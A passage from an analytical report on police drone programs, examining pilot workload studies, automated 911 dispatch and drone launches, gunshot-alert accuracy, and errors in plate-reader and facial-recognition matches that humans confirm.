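| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload in pilots' own ratings, rescaled | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Workload barely changed when the number of drones more than doubled, and awareness scores rose slightly. Adams and colleagues write that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

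The workload result is believable, probably because the pilots were mostly watching for airplanes and helicopters, and adding delivery drones does not add to that traffic. Eye trackers recorded that 67% of the pilots' glances at the four displays went to the map of crewed aircraft and 29% to the display of Wing's own drones. The pilots had no packages to assign and no routes to fly. Their only real decision was whether to pause the system, because the researchers had left out the only other command, an order to land immediately.

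The awareness scores are much less reassuring. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not reacted to the bad weather more than two minutes after the report changed, and three of them still had not reacted after more than five minutes. The researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect a new report, and this was the only event in the hour that required them to act. The pilots had the smaller number of drones and their workload was in the normal range, so overload cannot explain why they did not react sooner.

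A score of 93% can hide such a failure because of how the researchers marked the answers. Two of the three questions in each part asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or operation soon. The right answer was "no", but after the weather turned it counted only if the pilot had already paused the system. The other question asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and any aircraft on the display counted as correct in the four parts without an encounter. A pilot who never noticed the weather, answered "no" every time and named an aircraft at random would still get at least 14 of the 18 questions (78%) right. The aircraft question did reveal a problem during the encounters, when the same pilot failed to identify the approaching aircraft in both sessions.

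Another weakness is that every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice with the same tasks. Adams and colleagues attributed the improved awareness scores to learning, and learning could equally have hidden some harm from the extra drones. Starting half the pilots with the larger fleet would have dealt with this. The larger fleet's size also varied for reasons the researchers could not find, averaging 90 drones in the first week and 62 in the second.

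Adams and colleagues calculated that six pilots were enough to detect a medium-sized effect. That may be true for average workload, which the sensors measured continuously, but it isn't true for rare failures, because the six pilots faced only 12 weather changes in total.

The researchers also compared the results with a computer model, in which workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones:

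workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)

Here a is the workload of supervising one drone, n is the number of drones and r sets how quickly workload grows. With r at 0.5, the value in the study, going from 29 drones to 76 raises workload by a little under a fifth. The model predicted a workload of about 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both of which would mean overload, but the sensors gave about 29. Adams and colleagues blame the modelling tool. They may be right, but the two methods differ by about a factor of three on the level of workload, so neither number deserves much weight by itself.

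The value of r is based partly on Adams's earlier work in OFFSET, a US military research program in which one person directed a swarm of about 100 robots. A swarm commander gives orders to groups of robots and does not follow each robot. OFFSET and the Wing trial are therefore both evidence about machines that rarely need individual attention.

An award from the Universities Space Research Association paid for the Wing trial, and the paper carries a notice that its contents are not the official views of NASA or the US government. Wing provided the pilots, the simulator and the building, and its staff triggered the simulated aircraft encounters. The company would benefit if regulators allowed more drones per pilot. This doesn't justify dismissing the data, but a repeat of the trial without Wing's involvement would be very valuable. Adams and colleagues call the study a baseline, and they planned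 a second phase to vary the conditions they expect to affect pilots, such as the size and geography of the area.

### When the pilot has to know each drone's condition

Xu and colleagues gave their pilots a task in which individual drones did need help. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, wore a headset that showed a miniature three-dimensional city with drones inspecting its buildings. The drones flew themselves, but when one lost its GPS signal, the pilot had to fly it by hand to a safer spot. Each pilot did the task for seven minutes with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilot about the drones and the mission's progress.

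| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload in pilots' own ratings (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Going from 5 drones to 10 nearly doubled the amount of inspection, but the pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell by more than a quarter. A police department that judged its multi-drone program by calls answered would see a large improvement and miss the drop in awareness. Output per drone fell with 15 drones, perhaps partly because the buildings had only 532 points to inspect and the fleet was running out of work.

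The pilots also worked differently as the fleet grew. With 5 drones, they planned ahead and rerouted individual aircraft to finish the job faster. With 15, several pilots left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it" and that 15 was only for a simulator. Responding to alerts is a sensible way to cope, but the pilot no longer looks for problems the software has missed.

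This study is as small as Wing's, and Xu and colleagues call it exploratory. They did not test emergencies such as search and rescue, and their pilots had only brief practice with an unfamiliar headset. Still, they varied the order of the fleets, which makes practice a less likely explanation for the differences. The results are fairly encouraging for the FAA's limit of four, since awareness was high with five drones. But no session used a single drone, so the study cannot show how much a pilot loses going from one drone to four.

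The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because their pilots needed to know different things. Wing's pilots had to know about the airspace, which was the same regardless of how many drones they had, while Xu and colleagues' pilots had to know about each drone, so every additional drone gave them more to know. Whether one person can supervise many drones depends less on the number of drones than on how much the person needs to know about each one.

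Watching even one drone can be demanding. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a single simulated vehicle while up to three others approached it. With only screens, they rated their awareness at 21.3 on average for a ground vehicle and 16.0 for a drone, and they reported a higher workload for the drone. A vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of the danger raised the awareness rating for the drone to 21.5 with no significant increase in workload.

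The comparison between vehicles is not quite fair, because danger could come from 14 positions around the drone but only 8 around the ground vehicle. The figures are also participants' opinions of their own awareness, which can be wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test anyone with several drones, so their study neither supports nor undermines the FAA's limit. The vest is still interesting for police work because a pilot could feel a traffic alert while watching the video.

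### Whether the delivery results apply to police pilots

A police drone flies to a call so that someone can watch the video, work out what is happening and tell the officers. Wing's delivery pilots did none of this. A delivery drone's camera image matters little as long as the package arrives, and in the trial the pilots did not even have to talk to staff at the launch sites.

On the Santa Monica call with the teenagers and the apparent handgun, a pilot who was also handling a second emergency might have reported the gun and switched away before the gas cartridge appeared. The software would have kept the drone in position and clear of buildings, and the flight would have been recorded as a success.

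A pilot watching a developing incident might be able to look away for 10 seconds and then need a full minute to catch up and update the officers. These numbers, again illustrative, give a fan-out of 10/60 + 1, or about 1.2, which in practice means one drone. A drone flying to a call or back to its dock may need almost no attention for several minutes. One pilot could therefore reasonably look after one scene and three drones in transit, yet be unable to cope with two scenes and no other drones. A limit on scenes per pilot would fit police work better than a limit on aircraft per pilot.

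Departments could also divide the job, as Miami Beach does by giving the radio to a second person. If a department gave each scene its own observer and had one pilot supervise all the flights, that pilot's work would be much like that in Wing's simulator, and the delivery results would be far more relevant. But four scenes would need four observers, which would eliminate most of the saving in staff. Software that keeps the camera on a person or vehicle might let an observer look away for longer, provided it follows the right one.

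Supporters of multi-drone waivers can reply that a second call would often get no drone otherwise, and that a drone with half of a pilot's attention is better than none. That is true in many cases. Officers can watch the video on their own phones, and a pilot who glances at a burning building every minute still learns where the fire is spreading. The argument is weaker when officers believe that the pilot is watching a suspect continuously, because they may take silence on the radio to mean that nothing has changed. A department could reduce this danger by having pilots announce when they turn to another scene. It could also forbid pilots to call off patrol officers after only a brief look.

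A direct test would not be hard to design. Police pilots could handle one simulated emergency in some trials and two at once in others, in varying order. Each video would include a detail that changes what officers should do. Researchers could count the details pilots miss and the wrong descriptions they give over the radio. Departments that already hold the waivers could also report how often one pilot has two active scenes, which their flight logs should show.

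It is unclear who would require either of these. The FAA asks applicants about workload because an overloaded pilot might hit another aircraft or drop a drone on someone. Its job as an aviation regulator doesn't include checking whether the pilot correctly tells a lighter from a gun, so a department can meet every FAA requirement without anyone having examined that part of the pilot's work.

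## How emergency dispatch and drone launch are being automated

In early drone programs, a person decided whether to send a drone to a call, usually after a call taker had typed up the emergency. Software companies have since shortened the time between call and launch, mainly by showing pilots the emergency sooner, and several now advertise launches that need no human approval. Vendors call both changes automatic, so it is hard to tell from their announcements whether a person still decides to launch.

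### From the call taker to the pilot

In the older sequence, the drone pilot reads the same CAD entry as the dispatcher, decides whether to launch and copies the address into the flight software. Police in Grand Chute, Wisconsin, who began a trial in April 2025, work much like this. A certified officer enters the address and reviews the route the software has planned, according to DroneXL (2026).

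Software could make part of the launch decision. It can check the weather and the drone's range at least as well as a person can, and department policy settles many questions about call types. Choosing between two emergencies is harder, as is diverting a drone mid-flight to a more serious call, which CJTTEC also counts as part of the job. A person who has followed both calls probably contributes most to these choices.

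Waiting for the call taker to enter the call delays the response. Skydio reports that in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, more than four minutes used to pass before a patrol officer began responding. Chula Vista's Live911 software shortens the wait by letting a pilot listen to callers, but only one at a time. Automatic transcription removes that limit because software can search every call at once.

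### Software that flags calls

In July 2026, police in Fairfax County, Virginia, announced a system that transcribes every 911 call as it happens, using software from Prepared, which belongs to the police equipment company Axon. When the software detects an incident that qualifies for a drone under the county's dispatch protocols, it notifies the real-time crime center, a police control room where staff monitor cameras, sensor alerts and drones. Staff there can launch a drone while the dispatcher is still questioning the caller.

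The Fairfax County Police Department stresses that the software assists 911 professionals and that dispatchers still make the dispatch decisions. Those decisions cover officers and ambulances, but crime center staff decide whether to launch the drone. They have not spoken to the caller and may act before the dispatcher has worked out what is wrong. The announcement's text says that people decide whether to launch after an alert, but a photo caption describes a dock "ready to automatically deploy".

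Other vendors offer something similar. Motorola Solutions' *The rise of Drone as First Responder (DFR)* describes software that picks out words such as "gun" or "heart attack" and suggests a launch to the pilot. In a release about its new drone, BRINC (2026) presents the same software as a way to help dispatchers decide whether to send medical supplies. A person is in the loop in both accounts. The software would also have flagged the word "gun" in Chula Vista's taco shop call, where the gun turned out to be a cigarette lighter, so a flag is only a reason to look at a call.

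Flags also determine which calls a pilot never considers. Los Angeles police receive more than 9,000 markers a day in Skydio's flight software, each a possible destination for a drone. At about one every ten seconds, there are too many for a pilot to weigh individually. If software sorts or hides the markers, it does much of the selection before anyone approves a flight. Nobody has to approve leaving a call unflagged, and a mistake of that kind is unlikely to be noticed. The Fairfax announcement doesn't give error rates for either flagged or unflagged calls.

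Winston-Salem's pilots may have little time to think before approving a launch. Skydio reports that since the department connected Prepared to its drones, a drone is airborne "within 10 seconds of the 911 call". On its product page, Skydio promises that an operator can confirm a launch and have a drone airborne in less than 16 seconds (Skydio), so takeoff alone may use up most of the 10. Skydio may be counting from when the call appears on the pilot's screen. If it counts from when somebody answers the phone, the pilot's approval is close to a formality, since few callers can give an address and explain the problem in that time.

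### When dispatchers do not act on an alert

The best test of whether alerts change what dispatchers do is a randomised trial of cardiac arrest alerts, run in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) reports that a machine-learning model analysed 169,049 emergency calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert for a randomly chosen half of the flagged calls, and the researchers hid it for the other half.

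| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged calls | 2,581 | 2,661 |
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |

The difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). But across all calls, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers working without it recognised 77.5%.

Dispatchers who received alerts still missed 22 cardiac arrests. They would have missed about 30 at the other group's rate, so the alerts may have helped in about eight cases or in none, and the trial was too small to tell which. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. An improvement of 7 points would mean catching most of the arrests that dispatchers were missing.

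Dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because only one flagged call in eight was a real cardiac arrest. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018, so a current model would presumably raise fewer false alarms. But the trial shows that a human check can fail by blocking a correct alert. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against other evidence, would instead lead dispatchers to approve a wrong one. Launching a drone on every alert would avoid blocking correct ones, but in Copenhagen it would have sent seven of every eight drones to someone whose heart had not stopped.

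Some dispatch centers now let AI answer the phone, so far mainly on non-emergency lines. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported that more than a dozen centers were using a voice assistant from the start-up Aurelian, including those serving Snohomish County, Washington, and Chattanooga, Tennessee. The assistant takes reports of noise or bad parking and transfers the caller to a person if it detects an emergency. This saves staff time, since the same people often answer both emergency and non-emergency lines. But people sometimes call the non-emergency line in a crisis, and no human can notice until the assistant transfers the call. How often it fails to transfer such callers is therefore the most important measure of its performance.

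### Launching before the dispatcher acts

In April 2025 Flock Safety, which sells drones and license plate cameras, connected Prepared's transcripts to its flight software under the name Flock911. The pilot reads the transcript during the call, sees the caller's position on the flight screen, and sends the drone there with a click. Flock Safety's *Faster Than CAD* (2025) promises a "negative response time", meaning the drone can be over the scene before the normal dispatch process begins.

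Reports differed on whether a person was still involved. McNabb (2025), in *Flock Safety Launches Real-Time 911 Drone Response and New Georgia Manufacturing Facility*, wrote that Flock Safety's system "automatically deploys a drone" once it has the transcript. In its press release, Flock Safety (2025) called the product "fully automated" but said a pilot gets the drone to the scene. The company's wording probably caused the confusion. In a later update, Flock Safety (2025) offered to "dispatch drones automatically to calls with one tap", which means a person starts the automatic flight.

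The person who taps to launch the drone has less information than a dispatcher would. A click in Flock's system sends the drone to the caller's GPS coordinates, but the caller may not be at the scene, as when a driver reports a crash from a mile down the road. A dispatcher would ask where the crash was, but by then the drone is on its way. This error is usually minor because the pilot can keep reading the transcript and redirect the drone. It is more serious if the first few words of a call justified a flight over someone's home, but the next few would have shown that no flight was needed.

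Police in Dunwoody, Georgia, were among the first to use the link, and Prosper Police Department's *Press Conference & Public Information Session* (2025) announced the first Texas program to include it. Neither department appears to have published a comparison of response times before and after adopting it, and most of the figures come from the companies. Adam Bry, Skydio's chief executive, told a conference in August 2026 that a similar connection to Prepared saves one to two minutes. He also said drones have sometimes arrived before anyone announced the incident over the dispatch radio (Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026)). Skydio claimed a saving of "several minutes on critical incidents" in a post from about the same time, but Bry's smaller number is more believable as a typical figure.

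Who decides to launch is also changing. Flock now lets patrol officers launch a drone from their phones, because agencies told the company they could not staff a pilot's seat around the clock. An officer driving to a call then has to judge whether it needs a drone. Police in St. Joseph, Missouri, instead train their dispatchers as drone pilots. This returns the launch decision to someone trained to question callers, but a dispatcher flying a drone has less attention for the next call.

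Police1 describes the emerging sequence in six steps: a call arrives, the incident is identified, a drone is selected, the drone takes off, information comes back, and finally "a human" makes "the operational decision". In Chula Vista's original program, the teleoperator's decision came before takeoff. If departments adopt the new order, a person will decide what to do about the video but not whether to collect it.

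### License plate hits

Fixed roadside cameras read license plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. In 2024, police in Scottsdale, Arizona, agreed to be the first to connect Flock's cameras to rooftop drones. Under the plan described in Axios' *A police drone might respond to your next 911 call*, an officer or dispatcher would push a button after a match with a stolen car or an abducted child alert, and a drone would reach the camera's location in under 90 seconds. Skydio offers a similar connection, with "one click" between the alert and the flight (Skydio).

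In both the vendors' descriptions and the Scottsdale plan, a person starts the flight. That person can check the alert more easily than a pilot can check a 911 call, because they can compare the camera's photograph with the plate on the list. But a car going 40 miles an hour covers a mile in 90 seconds, so there is strong pressure to launch first and check while the drone is on its way. Once the drone arrives, the pilot has to find the car again among others. In departments whose drones carry plate readers, software helps with this.

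### The reviewer behind a gunshot alert

Gunshot sensors are the trigger that vendors most often present as automatic. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones placed around a neighborhood. When several pick up a bang, a computer estimates where it came from and classifies it. An employee of SoundThinking, the company that runs the system, then listens to the recording and examines the waveform, the direction of the sound and the number of sensors that detected it. The employee confirms or changes the classification, and police receive an alert only if the sound is still classified as gunfire.

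The company designed this review to take less than 60 seconds. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the average time from the sound to the alert was 43 seconds in June 2023.

The reviewer checks every alert before it reaches the police and, together with the software, rejects most of what the sensors pick up. In that sense the review is a real check. But the software dismisses some sounds without any person hearing them. The reviewer also judges each recording in under a minute, from the sound alone, and cannot see whether anyone is hurt or whether a drone would help.

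New York's contract also gives the company a reason to send doubtful alerts. It requires a score of at least 90%, calculated as follows:

score = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2 others. Its score was 102/122, or 84%, short of the required 90%. If reviewers had also passed 78 firecrackers as gunfire, the score would have been 180/200, or exactly 90%. False alarms don't lower the score and can raise it. There is no evidence that reviewers have exploited this, and a company with too many false alarms would risk losing its customers, but the contract's financial penalty applies only to missed gunfire.

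The Comptroller recommended a standard that accounts for the many alerts police cannot confirm. The NYPD replied that it was open to suggestions but that nobody had proposed a specific formula. It was still using ShotSpotter in February 2026, when it issued its *ShotSpotter Impact & Use Policy* (2026).

### What 100 gunshot alerts would send a drone to

The audit can be used to estimate what would happen if every alert launched a drone. New York police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. The right-hand column scales the results to 100 alerts.

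| What officers found | Alerts in June 2023 | Per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting, also reported to 911 | 89 | 9 |
| Confirmed shooting, no 911 call | 33 | 4 |
| Unconfirmed: no evidence of a shooting | 771 | 82 |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5 |

So 87 of 100 drones would fly to a place where officers confirmed no shooting. June was fairly typical. In the eight months the auditors sampled, officers confirmed 8% to 20% of alerts each month, which means 80 to 92 of every 100 drones would make such a flight.

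Some of these 87 alerts may still have been gunfire, since people can fire a gun and leave nothing behind that officers find. The police department objects that later investigation may confirm some of these cases, but it doesn't track how many. SoundThinking argues that about 80% of gunfire goes unreported, and cites Pueblo, Colorado, where police received 911 calls for only 608 of 3,383 alerts. But there would also be few calls if many of the alerts were not gunfire. The 4,300 shell casings that Pueblo police recovered are better evidence, because they show that there was a substantial amount of real gunfire.

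About four flights in 100 would go to a confirmed shooting that no one had phoned in (the table's second row), which is the benefit specific to the sensors. Those could be the most valuable flights, because a wounded person may be there with no help coming. Over two years, alerts led Pueblo's responders to 37 victims who received first aid, roughly one for every 91 alerts. The sensors can also give police a head start on shootings that someone reports later.

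Whether 87 fruitless flights are too many depends on what they replace. New York officers went to all 940 alerts and spent about 427 hours on those they could not confirm. A drone could look first, and its thermal camera might find warm casings that officers would miss. But every flight films people who live near a sensor and may take the nearest drone away from a more certain emergency. Officers who hear that a drone is over a "shooting" will also arrive expecting a gunman, though most of the time they will find no evidence of one.

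Requiring a pilot's approval would do little to reduce the 87. ShotSpotter's reviewer has already listened to the recording, and the pilot who receives the result usually has no better information about whether the sound was a gunshot. The pilot can still hold back the drone because of wind or send it to a more urgent call, so the approval is a real check on how the department uses its drone, but it does little to check whether the alert is correct.

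### Whether any agency launches without approval

Companies have predicted gunshot-triggered launches for years. In 2021 ShotSpotter and the Israeli drone company Airobotics planned a system in Israel that would send a drone to the coordinates of a gunshot "instantly" (DroneDJ (2021)). Charlton, a marketing manager at Skydio, forecast in *A letter to the American public* (2024) that drones would launch automatically at the sound of gunfire in select cities "starting this year". SoundThinking's datasheet *Advanced Gunshot Detection Meets Rapid Drone Response* (2025) describes such launches in the present tense: the alert arrives and "the drone automatically launches".

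Police in Pueblo, a SoundThinking customer, do not launch drones without approval. SoundThinking's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration* gives the reasons as wind and other weather, other drone missions nearby, and alerts outside the drones' range. The same article says the system will allow automatic launch "when fully operational". In Omaha, Nebraska, the alert appears on the drone dashboard and a pilot can launch in about 20 seconds, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*.

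Software could eventually handle all of Pueblo's reasons for having a person approve launches. A weather station can measure the wind, and the flight software already tracks which drones are busy and how far they can fly. The article doesn't include the argument that a person should judge whether the alert justifies a flight. If the department doesn't think a person needs to make that judgment, the approval step will disappear when the software is ready.

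Las Vegas is the department most likely to have already dropped human approval for drone launches. Governing reports that drones there launch "either by an operator or automatically", but other accounts describe people launching them. *Las Vegas Police to Expand Drone System with 13 Skyports* (2025) describes "centralized pilots" sending drones within seconds of a call. Gov1's *Photos* reports eight pilot bays in the control center and describes the docked drones as remotely operated. The department's own slides (LVMPD) list 16 pilots, who can see calls in the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system in real time.

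The number of flights does not require automatic launches either. The department flew 2,270 missions in April 2026, or about 76 a day. The two shifts on its slides cover seventeen and a half hours, so the pilots on duty would together have to approve one launch every 14 minutes on average. "Automatically" in the Governing article may mean that the drone flies itself after a person clicks to launch it, as it does in Flock's marketing. It may also mean that some kinds of alert launch a drone without anyone's approval. A launch log that records who or what started each flight would show which meaning is correct.

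Other examples are less clear. Miami Beach's "autonomous" launches still start with an officer's request. In 2024, police in Bee Cave, Texas, planned drones that would leave for a call without a pilot, but a person would first enter the address, and a pilot would take over at the scene (Fox News' *Texas police department to introduce drones as first response to emergency calls*). Motorola Solutions advertises that drones "can be set to launch automatically" when a high-priority call enters the CAD system, but doesn't name a department that uses the setting.

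In June 2026, Uruguay's interior ministry announced a system that connects ShotSpotter to docked drones across Montevideo. DroneDJ's *Hear a gunshot?* (2026) reports that the drones can launch automatically but describes no flights or results. Another product also replaces human reviewers like SoundThinking's with software, which validates the gunshot and launches a drone from a tube in under 10 seconds, according to Defense Advancement's *Autonomous Drone & Gunshot Detection System Enhances Public Safety Response*. The article names no police customer.

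No agency appears to have publicly documented routine drone launches without a person's approval. Some may have made them anyway, since the technology clearly exists and departments rarely publish how a flight began. The EFF describes a shift from human-operated surveillance to "AI-based autonomous drone use". That fairly describes how the drones fly, but there is still little evidence that departments have also automated the decision to launch.

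Departments may still have a person approve each launch partly because automating that step would save few staff. The FAA's waivers still require a pilot to be responsible for each flight, so a department that automates the launch still needs the pilot. This will change as pilots take on more drones. Bry said in August 2026 that more than 100 agencies had been enabled for multi-drone operations, and Omaha's pilots may already fly up to four drones each. A pilot who is watching one emergency when asked to approve a flight to another has a strong incentive to approve it first and review it later.

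### How much time automation saves

The case for speed is strong, particularly where police are slow. CJTTEC reports that average response times in New Orleans rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023. For a caller who would otherwise wait two hours, a drone that arrives in two minutes provides a different kind of service, even if it can only observe the scene.

Departments and vendors publish impressive times, but they do not all start the clock at the same point.

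| Program | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, Georgia | 70 seconds on average; first on scene for 72% of calls in 2024 | CJTTEC, from the department |
| Flock's drone system | 86 seconds on average | Flock Safety |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Typically within 90 seconds of a gunshot alert | SoundThinking, from the chief pilot |
| Winston-Salem, North Carolina | Within 120 seconds of launch | Skydio |
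| Las Vegas, Nevada | Ahead of patrol units nearly 70% of the time | LVMPD |

Newer programs report or expect similar gains. Police in Oceanside, California, halved response times for top-priority calls during a trial, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Tucson launched its program in December 2026 and expects drones to arrive in two to three minutes, according to FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026).

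These figures are strong evidence that drones often arrive first, since they fly in a straight line from a nearby roof, but weaker evidence that people are better off. Most of these figures come from departments defending a budget or companies selling the equipment, and none compares similar calls with and without a drone.

Public data suggested that New York police reached ShotSpotter alerts about five minutes faster than 911 calls, but an independent audit found a much smaller advantage. The public 911 figure covered robberies, burglaries and other emergencies as well as gunfire. When the auditors compared alerts only with 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, the average response times were 3 minutes 50 seconds and 5 minutes 28 seconds, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The alert times also left out ShotSpotter's 43-second review, and including it reduces the advantage to 55 seconds. The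 police department replies that witnesses may hesitate for minutes before calling 911, which would make the advantage larger. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the delay.

Speed is a much stronger argument for giving pilots information earlier than for removing their approval. By Bry's estimate, showing the pilot a call before it reaches the CAD system saves one to two minutes. Omaha's pilots launch about 20 seconds after an alert, and that includes the time the drone takes to leave its dock, so removing the pilot's approval would save less than 20 seconds. A department can therefore get most of the speed while keeping a person in the loop, as long as that person is not busy with other drones.

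Cardiac arrest is the best candidate for an exception. In a four-month Swedish trial summarised by Motorola Solutions, drones delivered a defibrillator in 11 of 12 flights and arrived before the ambulance in 64% of those cases, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds. A second study found a median gain of 3 minutes 14 seconds in the 37 cases where the drone arrived first. The chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute, so even 20 seconds matter. A wasted flight also does little harm, because it doesn't lead officers to expect a gunman. But only 14 of the 53 suspected cardiac arrests in the first trial were eligible for a drone, so an automatic launch would need reliable rules for when not to fly.

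## Human checks on machine tracking and identification

Software now helps drone operators pick out the right person or vehicle and keep it in view. It can hold the camera on a chosen target, read license plates, and search video for people who fit a written description. A reviewer normally confirms the result before officers act on it, but the value of that confirmation depends on what the reviewer can see and what else the reviewer knows.

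### What the operator decides and what the software decides

With the Shadow feature on Skydio's drones, the operator selects a person or vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the camera on it. If the operator also turns on following, the software sets the drone's position, speed and heading, according to Skydio's user manual. Bry compares Shadow's tracking to that of a novice or intermediate pilot, Police1 reports. Skydio is training the software in simulations to predict where a car will go, so that the drone can move before a building blocks the view.

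The operator can easily see when the drone has lost its target. A swap is harder to notice, for example when two people in dark jackets pass under a tree and the software starts following the wrong one. Shadow also works on thermal video, where the operator can't use clothing color to tell people apart. Tracking also can't correct a mistake in the initial selection. If a caller's description fits two men and the operator selects the wrong one, the drone will follow him reliably, and officers will hear that it has the suspect in view.

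Flock Safety's drones can read license plates from the air, and a company executive described them to police customers as "flying LPR cameras", according to the EFF. The pilot decides where to point the camera, and the software reads the plate and checks it against a hot list of wanted vehicles. The pilot can compare the software's reading with the photograph, but can't tell from the photograph whether the car is stolen.

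Searching by description leaves more to the software. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* describes a tool that lets police type a phrase such as "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and review the matching images. Some searches cover many hundreds of cameras, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People Not Cars*. The EFF notes that police can store and analyse drone footage like any other video. That footage could therefore be searched by description too.

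| | Operator chooses | Software chooses | Operator can check on screen | Operator can't check on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | The person or vehicle | Camera framing and, if following is on, the drone's movements | Whether the target still looks the same | Whether it is the person police want |
| Plate reading | Where the camera points | The characters, and whether they match a hot list | Whether the photograph shows those characters | Whether the hot list is correct |
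| Video search | The description and the cameras | Which images fit | Whether each result fits | Which images the software left out |

A result can fit the description and still be wrong. In 2025 San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. Flock's software found one by its appearance, but that car had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail. The case appears in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), a tally by a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers. The officers needed to compare the place and time of the sighting with those of the crime, since a closer look at the image would not have helped.

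### From a wrong plate read to a gunpoint stop

There appears to be no documented case of a wrongful stop based on a drone's plate reading. Readings from fixed cameras have led to many, and the person checking the alert has the same task with either source. On 11 February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, stopped a couple whose SUV had the plate APX 55X. The stolen vehicle on the hot list had the plate APX 55Y. The sequence below follows Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate*, with added notes on where someone could have caught the error.

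1. A Flock camera misread the last character, and the software matched the result to the stolen vehicle. Nobody could have stepped in here, because people do not review individual readings before the software compares them with the list.
2. The alert reached the police. Anyone who compared the photograph with the listed plate, one character at a time, could have caught the mistake in a few seconds.
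3. An officer drove up behind the SUV. He could have read the plate himself, but needed to know exactly which plate was stolen. "The camera flagged this car" was not enough.
4. A dispatcher checked the plate against the national crime database. This would have caught the mistake if the officers had waited for the answer.
5. The officers ordered both adults out at gunpoint and handcuffed them. Only then did the dispatcher report that the plate was clean. One officer asked, "Are you sure?" and then noticed the X.

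The dispatcher probably searched for the SUV's real plate, since the search found nothing. If so, someone had read the plate correctly and passed it on without noticing that it differed from the one in the alert. The department had a working check, but its officers drew their guns before they had the result.

### How often plate alerts are wrong

The Institute for Justice initially counted 27 wrongful stops, detentions and arrests involving fixed plate readers since 2018, and its list later grew to 37. In nearly two-thirds of the original cases, officers realised the mistake only after pointing guns at someone. The tally relies on news reports and court records, so it probably misses many mistakes that drew little attention and overrepresents frightening ones.

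Flock claims that its cameras capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately. But in Roseville, California, the cameras misread the plate in 71% of the 1,427 alerts that police received over two years about stolen cars and cars used in felonies. Both figures can be true, because very few passing cars are on a hot list. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million cars pass, 100 of them are listed, and one misreading in 300 happens to match a listed plate. At 93% accuracy, the cameras correctly flag 93 listed cars, but they also misread about 70,000 plates, which produces about 230 false alerts. Roughly 71% of all the alerts are then wrong, so a person who receives an alert should not assume that it is 93% likely to be right.

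Comparing the photograph with the alert catches only misreadings, which account for about a third of the mistakes in the Institute for Justice's tally. In the rest, officers misinterpreted the data, entered the wrong plate or failed to remove a car from the list. Sheriff's deputies in Contra Costa County, California, detained two brothers because police had recovered a stolen car but left it on the hot list, according to the EFF. The camera had read the plate correctly, so checking the photograph would not have revealed the error. To catch this kind of error, someone has to contact the agency that listed the car.

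These errors also occur in large departments. An audit in Los Angeles found that police had improperly investigated 161 people in two months because the system wrongly listed their cars as stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. The count shows that the problem is common, but without the total number of alerts, we can't tell how likely any one alert is to be wrong.

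### Facial recognition matches that became arrests

Police have used facial recognition for much longer than they have read plates from drones, so it offers the best evidence on how people confirm a machine's match. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, and the software compares the face with those in a database of mugshots or driver's licenses. It returns the most similar faces, even if the right person isn't in the database. Police policies commonly call the result an "investigative lead" and require officers to find other evidence before making an arrest.

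Police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union is suing on his behalf, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) describes the investigation in detail. The complaint presents one side's allegations, though parts of it quote the investigating officer's notes and the warrant application.

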